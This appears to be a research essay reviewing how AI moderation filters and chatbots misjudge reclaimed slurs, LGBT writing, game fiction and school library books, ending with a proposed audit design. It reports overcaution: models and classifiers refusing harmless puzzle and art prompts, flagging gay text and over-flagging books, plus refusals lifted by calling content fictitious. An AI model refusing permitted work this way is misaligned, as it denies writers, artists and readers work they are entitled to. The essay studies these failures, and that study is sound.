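Four of the nine systems were general language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and a 7-billion-parameter model called WildChat. Four were moderation systems: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and AllenAI's WildGuard. The ninth was Perspective API, an older Google service that scores comments for toxicity and is now being retired.

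The audit measures agreement between each system and the majority of annotators by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches. Let p_o be the share of posts on which they agree, and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Over all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. If a system calls 59% of posts reclaimed, as the annotators did, chance agreement is 0.59² + 0.41², or about 0.52, and a kappa of 0.30 means agreement on about 66% of posts. Agreement was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, where the best system, Llama 3.1, reached 0.04.

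WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Its overall accuracy of 37% implies that it also flagged about nine in ten derogatory uses, so if anything it flagged reclaimed uses slightly more often. It flagged about 96% of all the posts, so on this material it was little more than a slur detector, whichever labels are right.

The wording of the rules explains only some of the errors. Llama Guard flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates, even though its hate category covers text that "demeans or dehumanizes people" and affectionate uses do neither. It seems to have misapplied its policy. ShieldGemma's policy explicitly names racial slurs, so a model that flags them may be following its instructions.

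### How far to trust the labels

The labels come from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, for which Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) recruited six to nine annotators per slur through networks for AI researchers. They measured the annotators' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is much like kappa but allows more than two people. On whether a use was reclaimed, alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word.

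The annotators therefore agreed about the n-word no more than they would have by chance. Their majority label is close to random, so no system can reliably predict it. The three slurs also rank in the same order by annotator agreement as by system performance. Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail most on language reclaimed within Black communities. They may be right, but their figures can't separate the effect of reclaimed language from the effect of unreliable labels.

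The annotators also had to suppose that the author belonged to the targeted group, while most of the moderation systems received only the post. A system without information about the author could reasonably classify the post differently.

In a question closer to a filter's actual job, Chance and colleagues' survey also asked whether a moderation system should report each post, first supposing that the author was a group member and then an outsider. They compared the share who said yes with Perspective's score for an attack on identity. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 with a Black author and 0.14 with an outsider, so Perspective's scores were closer to respondents' judgments of outsiders' posts. Every post containing the n-word scored at least 0.40. Some of Perspective's other mistakes didn't depend on who the author was, such as its high score for a post about smoking 20 cigarettes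 at once, which used the f-word to mean cigarettes, as in British English.

The audit has other limits:

- The posts are not a sample of everyday speech. Of the 300, 141 came from DynaHate, a collection whose contributors wrote texts to fool hate-speech classifiers, and the researchers also used a toxicity classifier to choose posts.
- Chance and Chang had to turn different outputs into the same two labels. If Llama Guard flagged a post for any reason, they counted this as calling the slur derogatory. But a post can use a slur affectionately and threaten someone in the next sentence. Omni-Moderation gave many derogatory uses of the b-word low scores for hate, and it may have been right, since a woman can insult her boss with that word without attacking women.
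- WildGuard's developers built it mainly to judge requests to chatbots. Its result is a warning to platforms that might use it on posts, but poor evidence of how it does its intended job.
- The general models date from 2024 or earlier, and three of the four have fewer than ten billion parameters. Current models might read the same posts much better.

### Adding an exception to the rule

ShieldGemma takes its policy from the prompt, so Chance and Chang could add a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. This statement, like a merit defence, is a written exception to a broad rule. It at first appeared to work, raising ShieldGemma's F1 score from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain of any system.

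F1 combines precision and recall. In this test, precision is the share of posts a system calls reclaimed that the annotators also called reclaimed. Recall is the share of reclaimed posts that the system recognises. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Most posts in the collection are reclaimed uses, so this score favors lenient filters. A filter that never flagged anything would in effect call every post reclaimed, which would give it a precision of 0.59, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.74. ShieldGemma scored lower than that, even with the exception.

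ShieldGemma estimates the probability that a post breaks the policy, and the audit counts anything above 0.5 as a flag. The exception lowered this estimate by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. This gap was not consistent across slurs, which weakens the evidence that ShieldGemma had learned to tell the two uses apart. For the n-word, the estimate fell by 0.15 for reclaimed uses and 0.13 for derogatory ones. For the b-word, it fell more for derogatory uses (0.05) than for reclaimed ones (0.02). Chance and Chang conclude that ShieldGemma mostly became less likely to flag anything.

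This matters to anyone who writes an exception into a content rule. Suppose a filter screens 100 reclaimed and 100 hateful uses of a slur.

| Rule | Reclaimed uses flagged | Hateful uses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No exception | 70 | 80 |
| Exception that lowers every score | 45 | 60 |
| Exception that the filter understands | 45 | 78 |

Each exception saves 25 harmless posts, but the first lets through 20 more hateful ones and the second only two more. A company that counted only wrongful blocks would not see this difference. It could also get much the same result as the first exception by raising its threshold for blocking, without changing the rule. On a subject where a missed post does great harm, it would have little reason to let through 20 more hateful posts to save 25 harmless ones.

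For the general models, the audit compared a short instruction with a longer one that defined reclaimed and derogatory use. The longer instruction brought GPT-4o and Gemma 2 closer to the annotators' labels but moved Llama 3.1 and WildChat further away. With the short instruction, the models' explanations often cited emojis, hashtags or a playful tone, whereas with the definitions they repeated words such as "pride" and "camaraderie" and used the language of reclamation even to explain why a post was derogatory.

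The longer instruction also told the models to assume that the author belonged to the group, as the annotators had. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 may have improved because of that assumption rather than the definitions. Testing a third instruction with only the assumption would show which one mattered.

### An earlier test with worked examples

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, had already varied what they told models about an author. To build their dataset, QueerReclaimLex, they took 109 posts by Twitter users with non-binary pronouns in their profiles and replaced the slur in each with various LGBTQ+ slurs. Six gender-queer annotators judged 15.5% of the texts harmful if a member of the targeted group had written them, and 82.4% harmful if an outsider had. For group members' posts, agreement between annotators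 was 0.80 (kappa), so these labels are much more reliable than those for the 300 posts.

The researchers tested five systems that are now old, including Perspective, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. On 464 texts whose wording made clear that the writer was a group member, no system scored above 0.24 on F1, which here measures how well a system finds harmful posts. The recall figures imply that only about 15 of the 464 were harmful, and with so few violations, even a modest rate of wrongful flags makes F1 low. The scores imply that Llama 2, given basic instructions, caught 13 of the 15 and wrongly flagged about 200 other texts. When the prompt stated the author's identity and added four examples with explanations, it caught 11 and wrongly flagged about 70.

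The share of outsiders' harmful posts that Llama 2 caught rose from 54% to 81%, so it had not simply become more lenient. GPT-3.5 became more lenient and caught fewer of those posts than before. Stating the author's identity without examples hardly changed how Llama 2 treated group members' posts. So at least one old model could apply an exception properly when given both the author's identity and explained examples. A filter on a public platform usually doesn't have the author's identity and can't easily check a user's claim about it.

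### Blocking too much and too little

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024. They used equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, so they could measure both how often the services missed hate speech and how often they flagged harmless text. The table gives their results for HateXplain, a collection of short posts containing explicit hate speech, and SBIC, which contains subtler stereotypes and insinuations.

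| Service | Explicit set: harmless flagged | Explicit set: hateful missed | Subtle set: harmless flagged | Subtle set: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44.2% | 20.0% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 76.8% | 4.0% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 61.2% | 10.3% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 41.1% | 8.9% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 42.3% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

OpenAI's service flagged 41.1% of the harmless texts in the first set and missed 53.4% of the hateful ones in the second. Dependence on vocabulary explains these errors better than a policy of blocking when in doubt. Such a policy can't explain both, because a higher threshold would reduce the first error but worsen the second. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate. In one collection of 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people,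 Google's service flagged 385, so at least 185 of the flagged texts were harmless.

Both kinds of error can harm minority users. The services flagged too many reclaimed slurs and too many replies that challenged hate speech, and they missed coded hatred, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. The error rates depend heavily on the texts. On a collection of longer comments, Amazon's service flagged only 7.5% of harmless texts and missed 8.1% of hateful ones. Some of the errors may also come from poorly chosen thresholds, and the companies may have changed their services since 2024.

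A platform's choice of moderation system can matter as much as its rule. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), by Fasching and Lelkes, compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups and found that the same sentence often received very different scores. Some sentences praised a group but called it by a slur. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Mistral service treated the slur as harmful, while other systems gave more weight to the praise. Either answer can be defended, since many people would find such praise insulting from an outsider.

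### Sexual-content filters and LGBT text

All of these tests concern hate speech, but the gay and lesbian books in the Little Sisters case were stopped as obscene. The evidence on filters for sexual content is more limited. An early example comes from C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models, which excluded pages containing words from a blocklist. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the excluded pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 31% of the pages were in largely sexual groups. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law or politics.

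Of the identity terms checked in the C4 study, words for sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed with the excluded pages. Some of those pages were surely pornographic, so this result does not measure the false positive rate. *BLOOM* (2022), a paper about a multilingual language model, cites the C4 study as evidence that a list meant to remove pornography also removed LGBTQ+ text and African American English. The text is removed before training, so a model may know less about gay life even if it never refuses a request.

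The words that disappeared included "heterosexual" as well as "gay" and "lesbian". In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) found something similar in modern filters. They tested five services on online comments and on plot summaries of films and television episodes. They counted a summary as harmless if the work's age rating made it suitable for teenagers of 13 or 14. The services were more likely to wrongly flag harmless text as sexual if it was about gay people or straight people than if it was about no identity group.

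The film comparison was not matched by genre. The researchers classed a film as straight if it appeared in Wikipedia's list of American romantic comedies and not in its LGBT lists, so the straight group contained only romantic comedies, while the LGBT group covered every genre. If both groups attract sexual flags, this mismatch could hide a difference between how a gay love story and an equally explicit straight one are flagged.

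A more controlled test used short phrases in which only the identity word changed, such as "hug gay" and "hug male". Proebsting and colleagues divided each group's rate of wrongful flags by the overall rate, so a ratio of 1 is average. With OpenAI's filter, the ratio was 3.59 for LGBT identities, 1.83 for straight identities and close to zero for every other group. OpenAI had trained the filter on similar phrases to remove such associations, which apparently worked for race, religion and disability but not for sexual orientation. The ratios include flags of every kind, not only sexual ones.

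Results again differed by supplier. Across all the harmless texts, after adjusting for length and other features, LGBT-related text had about 1.7 times the odds of being wrongly flagged with OpenAI's service and twice the odds with Llama Guard. The odds were no higher with Anthropic's Claude, and straight-related text did not have higher odds with any of the three.

Even a filter that treated "gay" and "heterosexual" alike would affect gay writers more, because people rarely mention that someone is straight. In one set of about 445,000 comments that the study used, human readers marked 12,063 as being about LGBT people and 1,428 as being about straight people.

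*Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where queer AI researchers discussed filters for sexually explicit images. The participants feared that these filters flag queer bodies regardless of context, and asked whose norms define "sexually explicit". They drew on experience and earlier research, and did not measure any filter's errors.

### From hate speech to love scenes

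Both kinds of filter may wrongly learn to treat "gay" as a warning sign wherever it occurs if the word often appears in insults and pornography in their training data. The phrase test is the best evidence for this, because the rest of the text stayed the same.

In one respect, though, reclaimed slurs are harder to judge than love scenes, because judging a slur often requires knowing who wrote it, and the text may not reveal that. A reader can tell how explicit a love scene is from the scene alone. A system that fails on slurs could therefore still treat gay fiction fairly, so the kappa figures from Chance and Chang don't show how often a filter would block a gay novel.

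Filters also differ in their thresholds. Suppose a filter estimates a 2% chance that a straight love scene breaks the rules and a 3% chance for the same scene between two men. Both scenes pass if the threshold is 50%, but a threshold of 2.5%, which a company might choose if it feared that a character could be a minor, blocks only the gay scene. So a bias too small to matter in a hate-speech filter could matter a great deal in a filter for sexual content.

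Love scenes are also easier to match with a majority version than slurs, which have no real equivalent in majority speech. Researchers could take a scene between a man and a woman, change the names and pronouns to make the couple same-sex, and compare how the two versions score under a vocabulary rule and under a harm-based one. The studies of C4 and the commercial filters did not do this, so the evidence for the prediction about vocabulary rules is fairly good for hate speech but only suggestive for sexual content.

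## Reports from AI systems in use

Anthropic's refusal rates don't reflect some of the safeguards on its live services, and most tests of filters use social media posts, comments or court rulings. There is much less documentation of what happens when people try to write stories with these products. The best recent evidence comes from a benchmark for game writers, which was not designed to measure refusals.

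### Game stories flagged as hacking

In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0*, Koenitz, Barbara and Palosaari Eladhari (2026) tested more than 30 models on designing interactive narratives, such as games whose story depends on the player's choices. The tasks included writing dialogue, inventing rules and building puzzles.

Safety filters blocked several harmless prompts. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Claude Fable 5 refused two puzzle prompts, one for game rules and one for a plot to fit a given outline. Both were flagged as "violative cyber content" in the error messages, and repeated attempts did not change the result.

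Eleven of the benchmark's original tasks suit a text model, and each has four prompts. Fable 5 wrongly refused 4 of these 44 prompts, or about 9%. In Anthropic's own tests through the API, the same model refused 0.01% of harmless requests. The two sets of requests were different, but the gap is more likely due to Anthropic's figure leaving out its cybersecurity classifiers, which the company admits block some harmless uses.

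These refusals fit the prediction that systems block uncertain cases on subjects where failing to block harmful content would do serious harm, but four prompts are too few to confirm it. Puzzles often involve codes, locks and ways past a guard, which may have triggered the classifier. The researchers did not vary the wording to test this.

Some of the other refusals disappeared on a second attempt, or once the researchers added that the content was fictitious. Adding this helps honest game designers, but anyone can make the same claim. Claude Sonnet 5, which scored the answers, also refused under two of the rating prompts to rate one puzzle by another model. A study that relies on AI judges can therefore lack ratings for the texts that are most important to examine.

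A few failures only looked like safety refusals. When one prompt asked for the story behind a character's childhood fear of bananas, a model replied that it did not want to invent details. Koenitz and colleagues solved this by telling the models that they were narrative designers making things up. Anyone counting refusals to write fiction has to separate these cases from refusals caused by a filter.

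### A painting of Oedipus and the Sphinx

In older research, Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues gave 13 queer artists access to GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3 for a five-week study in 2024 (*Un-Straightening Generative AI*, 2025). One artist asked for a painting of Oedipus and the Sphinx in the style of Gustave Moreau, a nineteenth-century French painter. The filter rejected her prompt twice and accepted the same wording on the third attempt.

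She suspected that the filter checked the finished picture, not the prompt. If so, the outcome depended on whether the model happened to draw the sphinx with bare breasts. A user whose picture fails such a check cannot tell from the result whether the subject is allowed.

DALL-E 3 rejected 401 of the artists' 2,092 attempts (19%). This is not an error rate, because many of the artists were trying to break the model, some wanted erotic images that a company may reasonably decline to make, and they often repeated prompts. Their impression that the filter was stricter about women and queer intimacy is worth testing, but they did not use matched prompts. The filter rejected "cop" and "police" and then accepted "police officer". With a filter this erratic, either difference could be due to chance.

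Complaints on company forums have the same weakness to a greater degree, because people rarely post about a scene that a model wrote without trouble. A complaint may also leave out the earlier messages that led to the refusal. Researchers can still use complaints to choose which myths or fairy tales to test.

### ChatGPT and the school libraries of Mason City

The Mason City school district in northern Iowa provides a much clearer example of an AI system applying an overbroad rule. Iowa's ban on school library books that describe a sex act took effect in July 2023, with penalties starting the following January. The district's administrators had no guidance from the state and wanted to finish reviewing books before the school year began. Bridgette Exman, the assistant superintendent, said it was "simply not feasible to read every book".

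According to Popular Science's *School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books* (2023), Exman and her colleagues listed commonly challenged books, then removed from the list those challenged for reasons other than sex. They asked ChatGPT whether each remaining book in their libraries contained "a description of a sex act". *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban* (Pendharkar, 2023) reported that ChatGPT answered yes for 19 of almost 50 books. The 19 included Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Alice Walker's *The Color Purple*, Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, Maya Angelou's memoir and *Friday Night Lights*, Buzz Bissinger's non-fiction book about high school football.

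The administrators gave ChatGPT only the titles, so it probably answered from what it had learned about the books. Bissinger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) that anyone who wants to ban a book "might as well read it". After his criticism, Exman reread *Friday Night Lights*, and the district put it back along with Sherman Alexie's *The Absolutely True Diary of a Part-Time Indian* and Lois Duncan's *Killing Mr. Griffin*.

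| Who checked | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mason City, first screening | Asked ChatGPT about a "sex act" in almost 50 books | 19 flagged |
| Popular Science | Asked ChatGPT which of the 19 had "explicit or sexual scenes" | 4 flagged |
| Mason City, second check | Review sites for 13 books; summaries and reading for 6 | 3 of the 19 reinstated |
| EPIC, a privacy group | Asked ChatGPT about a sex act in ten classics | *To Kill a Mockingbird* not flagged |

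The magazine's result is weaker evidence than it looks because the magazine had asked a different question. A novel can describe a rape in two sentences without containing what most people would call explicit scenes. The magazine's second finding is stronger evidence of unreliability. When it asked ChatGPT twice about *The Kite Runner*, the first answer was that the novel had little or no explicit sexual content, and the second confirmed that it describes a sexual assault.

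The district's own check, the best available measure, implies that 3 of the 19 flags (16%) were wrong under the law's wording. But the check was partly second-hand, since for 13 of the books, according to Exman as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, the district had used sources such as Common Sense Media and BookLooks, a site where parents review books.

There are no comparable results for the roughly 30 books that ChatGPT cleared. EPIC's *AI Harm Report* suggests that ChatGPT could also miss books, since *To Kill a Mockingbird* centres on a rape trial. But it is debatable whether the testimony in that novel counts as a description of a sex act, and EPIC tried only about ten books.

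The other 16 books matter more for the prediction about testimony and serious writing. Most probably contained what the law forbids, so ChatGPT applied the wording correctly. But if the law's purpose is to keep pornography away from children, *Beloved* and Angelou's memoir are still false positives.

ChatGPT did mention literary merit. According to ABC 6 News' *Mason City schools using A.I. to comply with state law*, Exman said it almost always gave a "yes but" answer, for instance that a passage served a literary purpose. This may have been a stock caveat rather than a judgment about each book. It made no difference either way, because the law has no merit exception for schools. Pat Hamilton, the superintendent, told Pendharkar, "The state of Iowa doesn't care about the educational value of these books."

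Hamilton also said the district acted months before the penalties began because he wanted teachers to feel safe from accusations that they had broken the law. Nobody would have punished the district for removing a book unnecessarily, so its incentives resembled those of a company that fears missing a violation much more than wrongly blocking content.

### Iowa's law after 2023

A federal judge blocked the library ban in December 2023. An appeals court lifted that order in August 2024 but rejected the state's argument that choosing school library books is government speech (Publishers Weekly, *Appeals Court Delivers a Mixed Decision in Iowa Book Banning Case*, 2024). The judge blocked the ban again in March 2025. The appeals court lifted the second order in April 2026, so schools must follow the ban while the case continues. In May it denied a rehearing in the companion case (U.S. Court of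 Appeals, Eighth Circuit, 2026). The publishers filed an amended complaint on 27 July (BookBrowse, *PRH initiates new phase of Iowa book ban case*).

Removals resumed quickly. *Iowa Lawmakers Hate Reading Books* (Jensen, 2026), a newsletter that campaigns against the law, reports that one district near Des Moines removed more than 210 titles and that at least nine districts removed George Orwell's *1984*. The lists differ by district. This may be partly because the libraries owned different books, but the differences also suggest that officials read the same definition differently. Jensen thinks schools are probably using AI again but offers no direct evidence.

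### Screening software in Texas schools

AI screening is better documented in Texas, where a 2025 law bans "indecent" and "profane" material from school libraries. In Pearland, ChatGPT flagged 57 books, including a graphic-novel version of *Lord of the Flies* and several books with "queer" in the title, according to beSpacific's *Texas schools are using AI to screen library books*.

K-12 Dive reported from district records that the New Braunfels school district, near San Antonio, has used or will use AI to review more than 3,000 books. Since June 2025, the district has removed about 1,500 books, restricted them or moved them to higher grades. PEN America's *1500 Books Banned in Texas* includes works by Homer, Shakespeare and Jane Austen, and the memoir of Elizabeth Smart, who survived a kidnapping. The AI did not necessarily cause these decisions. A local campaign group believes the district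 was targeting any book written for adults, a rule that would cover most classics whether a person or an AI applied it.

The district uses software from Bookmarked, a Dallas company that works with at least 150 Texas districts. Its chief executive, Steve Wandler, told K-12 Dive that the version then in use compared titles with online criticism and with lists of books that other districts had banned, and left the decision to school staff. That version did not examine the books' contents, but Wandler planned one that would.

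Software of this kind can spread a mistake. If one district wrongly removes a memoir, the title appears on a list, the software flags it in other districts, and each new removal makes the book look more suspect. Wandler said he shared the concern that districts might keep removing the same books. The number of districts that removed a book would then be weak evidence about the book, because the decisions were not independent.

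Staff who used the software had trouble telling what it was doing. In an email that 404 Media obtained for *‘BLOCKADE’*, a New Braunfels librarian wrote that it seemed to flag a book with "any content at all" and not to consider the whole work, but she could not say for sure. Brooke Stephens, a Utah activist who uses AI to find books to challenge, made a similar point about chatbots, writing that AI "generally errs on the side of over-application". She gave no figures, but her testimony is more persuasive than the same complaint from an opponent of removal, because she wants these books removed.

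The wording of a question affects a model's answer as much as the choice of model does. For *Debunking the Use of AI to Censor Library Collections*, written for the American Library Association, Stroshane (2026) asked ChatGPT to summarise the educational merits of books on a Texas politician's list of objectionable titles. ChatGPT found merits even in the books the politician most disliked. Stroshane calls this a more objective test, but asking for merits encourages praise, just as asking about sex acts encourages objections. A fairer prompt would give the model the full text and ask for the evidence on both sides.

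Stroshane has a better suggestion for how schools should use the answers, if they use AI at all. A favourable assessment could clear a challenged book quickly, while an unfavourable one would only send it to a committee of librarians and teachers, so a school would never remove a book based on a chatbot's assessment alone. The drawback is that no one would review the chatbot's false negatives, which is easier to accept for library books than for images of abuse.

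### Bans and reports at OpenAI

A novelist loses a few minutes when a prompt is refused, but can lose their account and the conversations in it if they are banned. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes the steps that lead from a refused prompt to a ban. Automated tools monitor what users type and upload. For images, OpenAI compares each file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, a method called hash matching, and uses a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, to look for new ones. Classifiers that consider context also check conversations. Human experts review a case only after a classifier flags it.

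The reviewers can therefore catch false positives but never see what the classifiers miss. How many false positives they catch depends on their instructions and on how much of the conversation they read, and OpenAI describes neither.

According to an OpenAI post, the company bans users who try to get the model to write stories in which minors are "put in sexually inappropriate and/or abusive situations". Read literally, that description covers Yvan Godbout's Quebec horror novel, *Hansel et Gretel*, and a survivor's autobiographical novel. The post also mentions content that "appears intended to fulfill sexual fantasies involving minors", a narrower description that covers neither novel. Users can't tell from the post which description decides a ban.

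OpenAI reports users in fewer circumstances than it bans them, at least for stories. It reports anyone who uploads or requests child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house that passes such reports to police. It bans users who try to obtain abusive stories, and also reports them "when apparent CSAM is involved". This wording suggests that prose alone usually leads to a ban without a report, but it leaves room for exceptions.

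OpenAI sent NCMEC 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the first half of 2024. More users and more ways to upload pictures could account for much of the rise. OpenAI's post does not include the number of bans over fiction, the appeal rate or the reversal rate, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it wrongly bans one novelist a year or thousands. The European Commission published a 30% reversal rate for online platforms, but that figure covers all kinds of posts and accounts, so it can't be used to estimate wrongful bans over fiction.

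### Reports that German police found not to be criminal

Police figures are an outside check on automated reports about images. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and judged that 99,375 of them, or 48%, did not concern a crime under German law.

This does not mean that classifiers were wrong about half the time. American companies report under American law and their own rules, so a report can be correct by those standards but describe conduct that is not criminal in Germany. The total also combines hash matches, classifier flags and user reports, which have very different error rates. Even an accurate classifier can produce a low share of correct flags when real violations are rare. Still, police received tens of thousands of reports about people whose conduct was not criminal in their own country, a much more serious consequence than a refused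 prompt.

The 48% figure is not a reliable guide to stories. Hash matching works because offenders repeatedly share the same files, and a match with a verified image leaves little to interpret. A newly written story matches nothing on a list, so a classifier has to decide from the words who is speaking, how old the characters are and how the text treats them. Errors about text could well be more common for that reason. They could also be less common, because a family's beach photograph can resemble an abuse image in ways that no paragraph would, and a story supplies context that a single picture lacks.

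### The growth of AI-generated abuse images

Companies have good reason to screen images aggressively. The Internet Watch Foundation found thousands of AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from very few in 2024. Reports to NCMEC involving generative AI rose from 67,000 in all of 2024 to 485,000 in the first half of 2025.

Most of the 2025 reports in the NCMEC figure came from Amazon, which had found abuse images in data collected for training AI models. Those reports do not show that anyone used AI to generate an image. The foundation's figure is a better guide to generated material because its analysts look at the videos, but it counts only what they find and so partly depends on where they search.

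Even with these corrections, generated videos have increased enough to affect how companies should set their filters. As violations become more common among the images a filter screens, a larger share of its flags will be correct, and each miss may put another picture of a real child's face into circulation. Neither count separates out prose, so a company that used them to justify a stricter filter for novels would need evidence that written requests are growing in the same way. OpenAI could provide that evidence by publishing its bans for stories separately from its bans for images.

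## A test built from the case records

Researchers have tested AI systems on court rulings, interviews, social media posts and short questions. Those studies did not compare a survivor's memoir, a gay novel or a dark fairy tale with a matched text on another subject, which would be the closest equivalent to the legal cases. A university group could do this with published texts. Checking whether the same systems miss material they should stop would be much harder, because the texts needed for that are illegal to make in some countries.

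### Choosing the texts

The passages would come from lawfully published books, reviews and court rulings.

| Set | Test texts | Matched controls |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors' accounts | Memoirs of abuse, reviews of them, rulings in abuse cases | Memoirs of war or illness, rulings on robbery, sex-education texts |
| Minority writing | Fiction and essays by gay, lesbian and Black writers, including reclaimed slurs and love scenes between adults | Similar writing by majority authors, and the same love scenes with names and pronouns changed |
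| Retellings | Dark versions of fairy tales and myths, reviews of them, the ruling on *Hansel et Gretel* | Versions of the same tales about murder or famine |

Each control should match its test text in length, genre and period. It should also contain about as many words from a published list of obscene, sexual and violent terms, like the one Wuhrmann and colleagues used to find passages for TF-RefusalBench. Survivors' accounts need two kinds of control because no single text matches them in every way. If a model refuses memoirs of abuse as often as sex-education leaflets, it is probably reacting to sexual vocabulary. If it refuses them as often as war memoirs, violence is the more likely cause.

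Some books in the legal record don't belong in the study. A court found Lauren Mastrosa's novel to be child abuse material, and Karen Fletcher pleaded guilty to distributing obscene stories. The group could use news reports and rulings about these cases, but not the works themselves.

Extracts from a book can cause legal trouble even if the book itself is lawful, as the arguments in the Godbout and Mastrosa cases showed. A file of several hundred extracts could therefore carry more risk than the books they came from. The group should leave out explicit passages and choose those that name the abuse, describe the child's fear or deal with the consequences. It can take the harder cases from court rulings. Wuhrmann and colleagues share their collection only with researchers who agree not to redistribute it. For books, the group could publish page references instead of text, which would also avoid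 copyright problems.

A model may recognise a famous book and answer from what critics wrote about it. To find out how much this matters, the group should include little-known books and show each passage with and without its title and author.

### Tasks, layers and outcomes

Researchers would ask models for summaries, translations, criticism and classification. For criticism, they might ask how the narrator's tone changes after she leaves home. For classification, they would supply a written rule and ask whether the passage breaks it. They would never ask a model to continue a scene, fill a gap or make anything more vivid, so the study would not request new sexual content.

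The group would send the same passages to a safety classifier alone, to a model through its developer interface without a system prompt, and to the consumer product. If the model summarises a memoir through the developer interface but the product refuses to, the cause is the product's system prompt or an added safeguard.

Refusals are the easiest outcome to score, and the AI judges used for TF-RefusalBench rarely disagreed about them. People should still check a sample, because AI judges can all make the same mistake.

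Omissions need a different method, since the same judges often disagreed about whether a summary had softened its source. Before the test, two readers could list the facts that any fair summary of a passage must include, such as who abused the child, what the court decided and how long the sentence was. Scorers would then only have to count the missing facts. The control summaries would show how many facts a model normally omits.

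Account warnings, suspensions and bans are harder to study because they apply to accounts, not prompts. The group would need separate accounts for test texts and controls, or it could not tell which texts had caused a ban. If none of ten accounts were banned, the true ban rate could still be 26%, however many prompts each account had sent. Opening dozens of accounts may also break a company's terms, and a flagged request could lead to a police report about a researcher.

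The group should therefore get written permission from each company first. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, found that none of seven leading developers fully protected outside researchers, and that companies sometimes suspended people who reported flaws. If a company knows which accounts belong to the study, though, it could treat them more leniently. It could instead agree to the study without being told the dates, and give the group a contact who can stop a mistaken report.

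The group should also appeal every ban and record how long the appeal takes. Bans may soon matter more in Britain. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reported that the regulator Ofcom will require platforms hosting user-shared content to permanently ban adults who share child sexual abuse material or groom children. The rules include exceptions for victims and would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. A wrongful ban under such a rule would be much more serious than a short suspension.

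### Who decides which refusals are wrong

Survivors, literary scholars and child-protection specialists should label the passages independently, without knowing where a passage came from or how any system handled it. They would judge whether each passage breaks the rule as written and whether the rule's purpose gives a reason to block it. If a passage breaks the rule as written but the purpose gives no reason to block it, that is evidence that the rule is overbroad.

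The three kinds of reader will sometimes disagree for good reasons. Suppose a memoir explains in detail how a coach won a family's trust. A survivor may think parents need to read it, while a specialist may worry an offender could learn from it. A majority vote would hide this disagreement, so the group should publish the error rates under each kind of reader's labels, along with a measure of agreement within and between the three kinds. If a model's error rate is 12% by the survivors' labels and 4% by the specialists', that gap is an important result.

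Poor agreement between labelers can also make a test useless, as it nearly did for the n-word posts in the study of reclaimed slurs. Labeling 50 passages first would show whether the questions are clear enough.

Affected people should help write the questions as well as answer them. Pranav and colleagues offer one model, a 90-minute workshop in which 16 queer participants used worksheets to examine four types of AI system. But the participants were all attending an AI conference, and each group had only 30 minutes for its analysis. The organisers acknowledge that their worksheets may have steered the groups towards similar findings. They also didn't compare the workshop with an ordinary audit, so they can't show that it finds problems other methods miss. A study of memoirs should recruit through survivors' organisations and allow much more time.

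Reading hundreds of accounts of abuse can harm readers, particularly survivors. The workshop participants raised a similar concern about queer workers who label homophobic abuse all day. The group should pay its readers, limit how much they read in a day, offer counselling and let them stop without losing their pay.

### How many prompts the study needs

Suppose a system refuses 5% of the controls and 10% of the survivors' accounts. The group wants an 80% chance of detecting that gap (80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two refusal rates and p̄ their average. The number of prompts needed in each group is

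n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.842 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.05, p₂ = 0.10 and p̄ = 0.075, the top of the fraction is about 1.086 and the bottom is 0.0025, so n is about 435, though rarer refusals require far more prompts.

| Controls refused | Test texts refused | Prompts needed per group |
|---|---|---|
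| 20% | 40% | 82 |
| 5% | 10% | 435 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,320 |
| 0.2% | 0.4% | about 11,740 |

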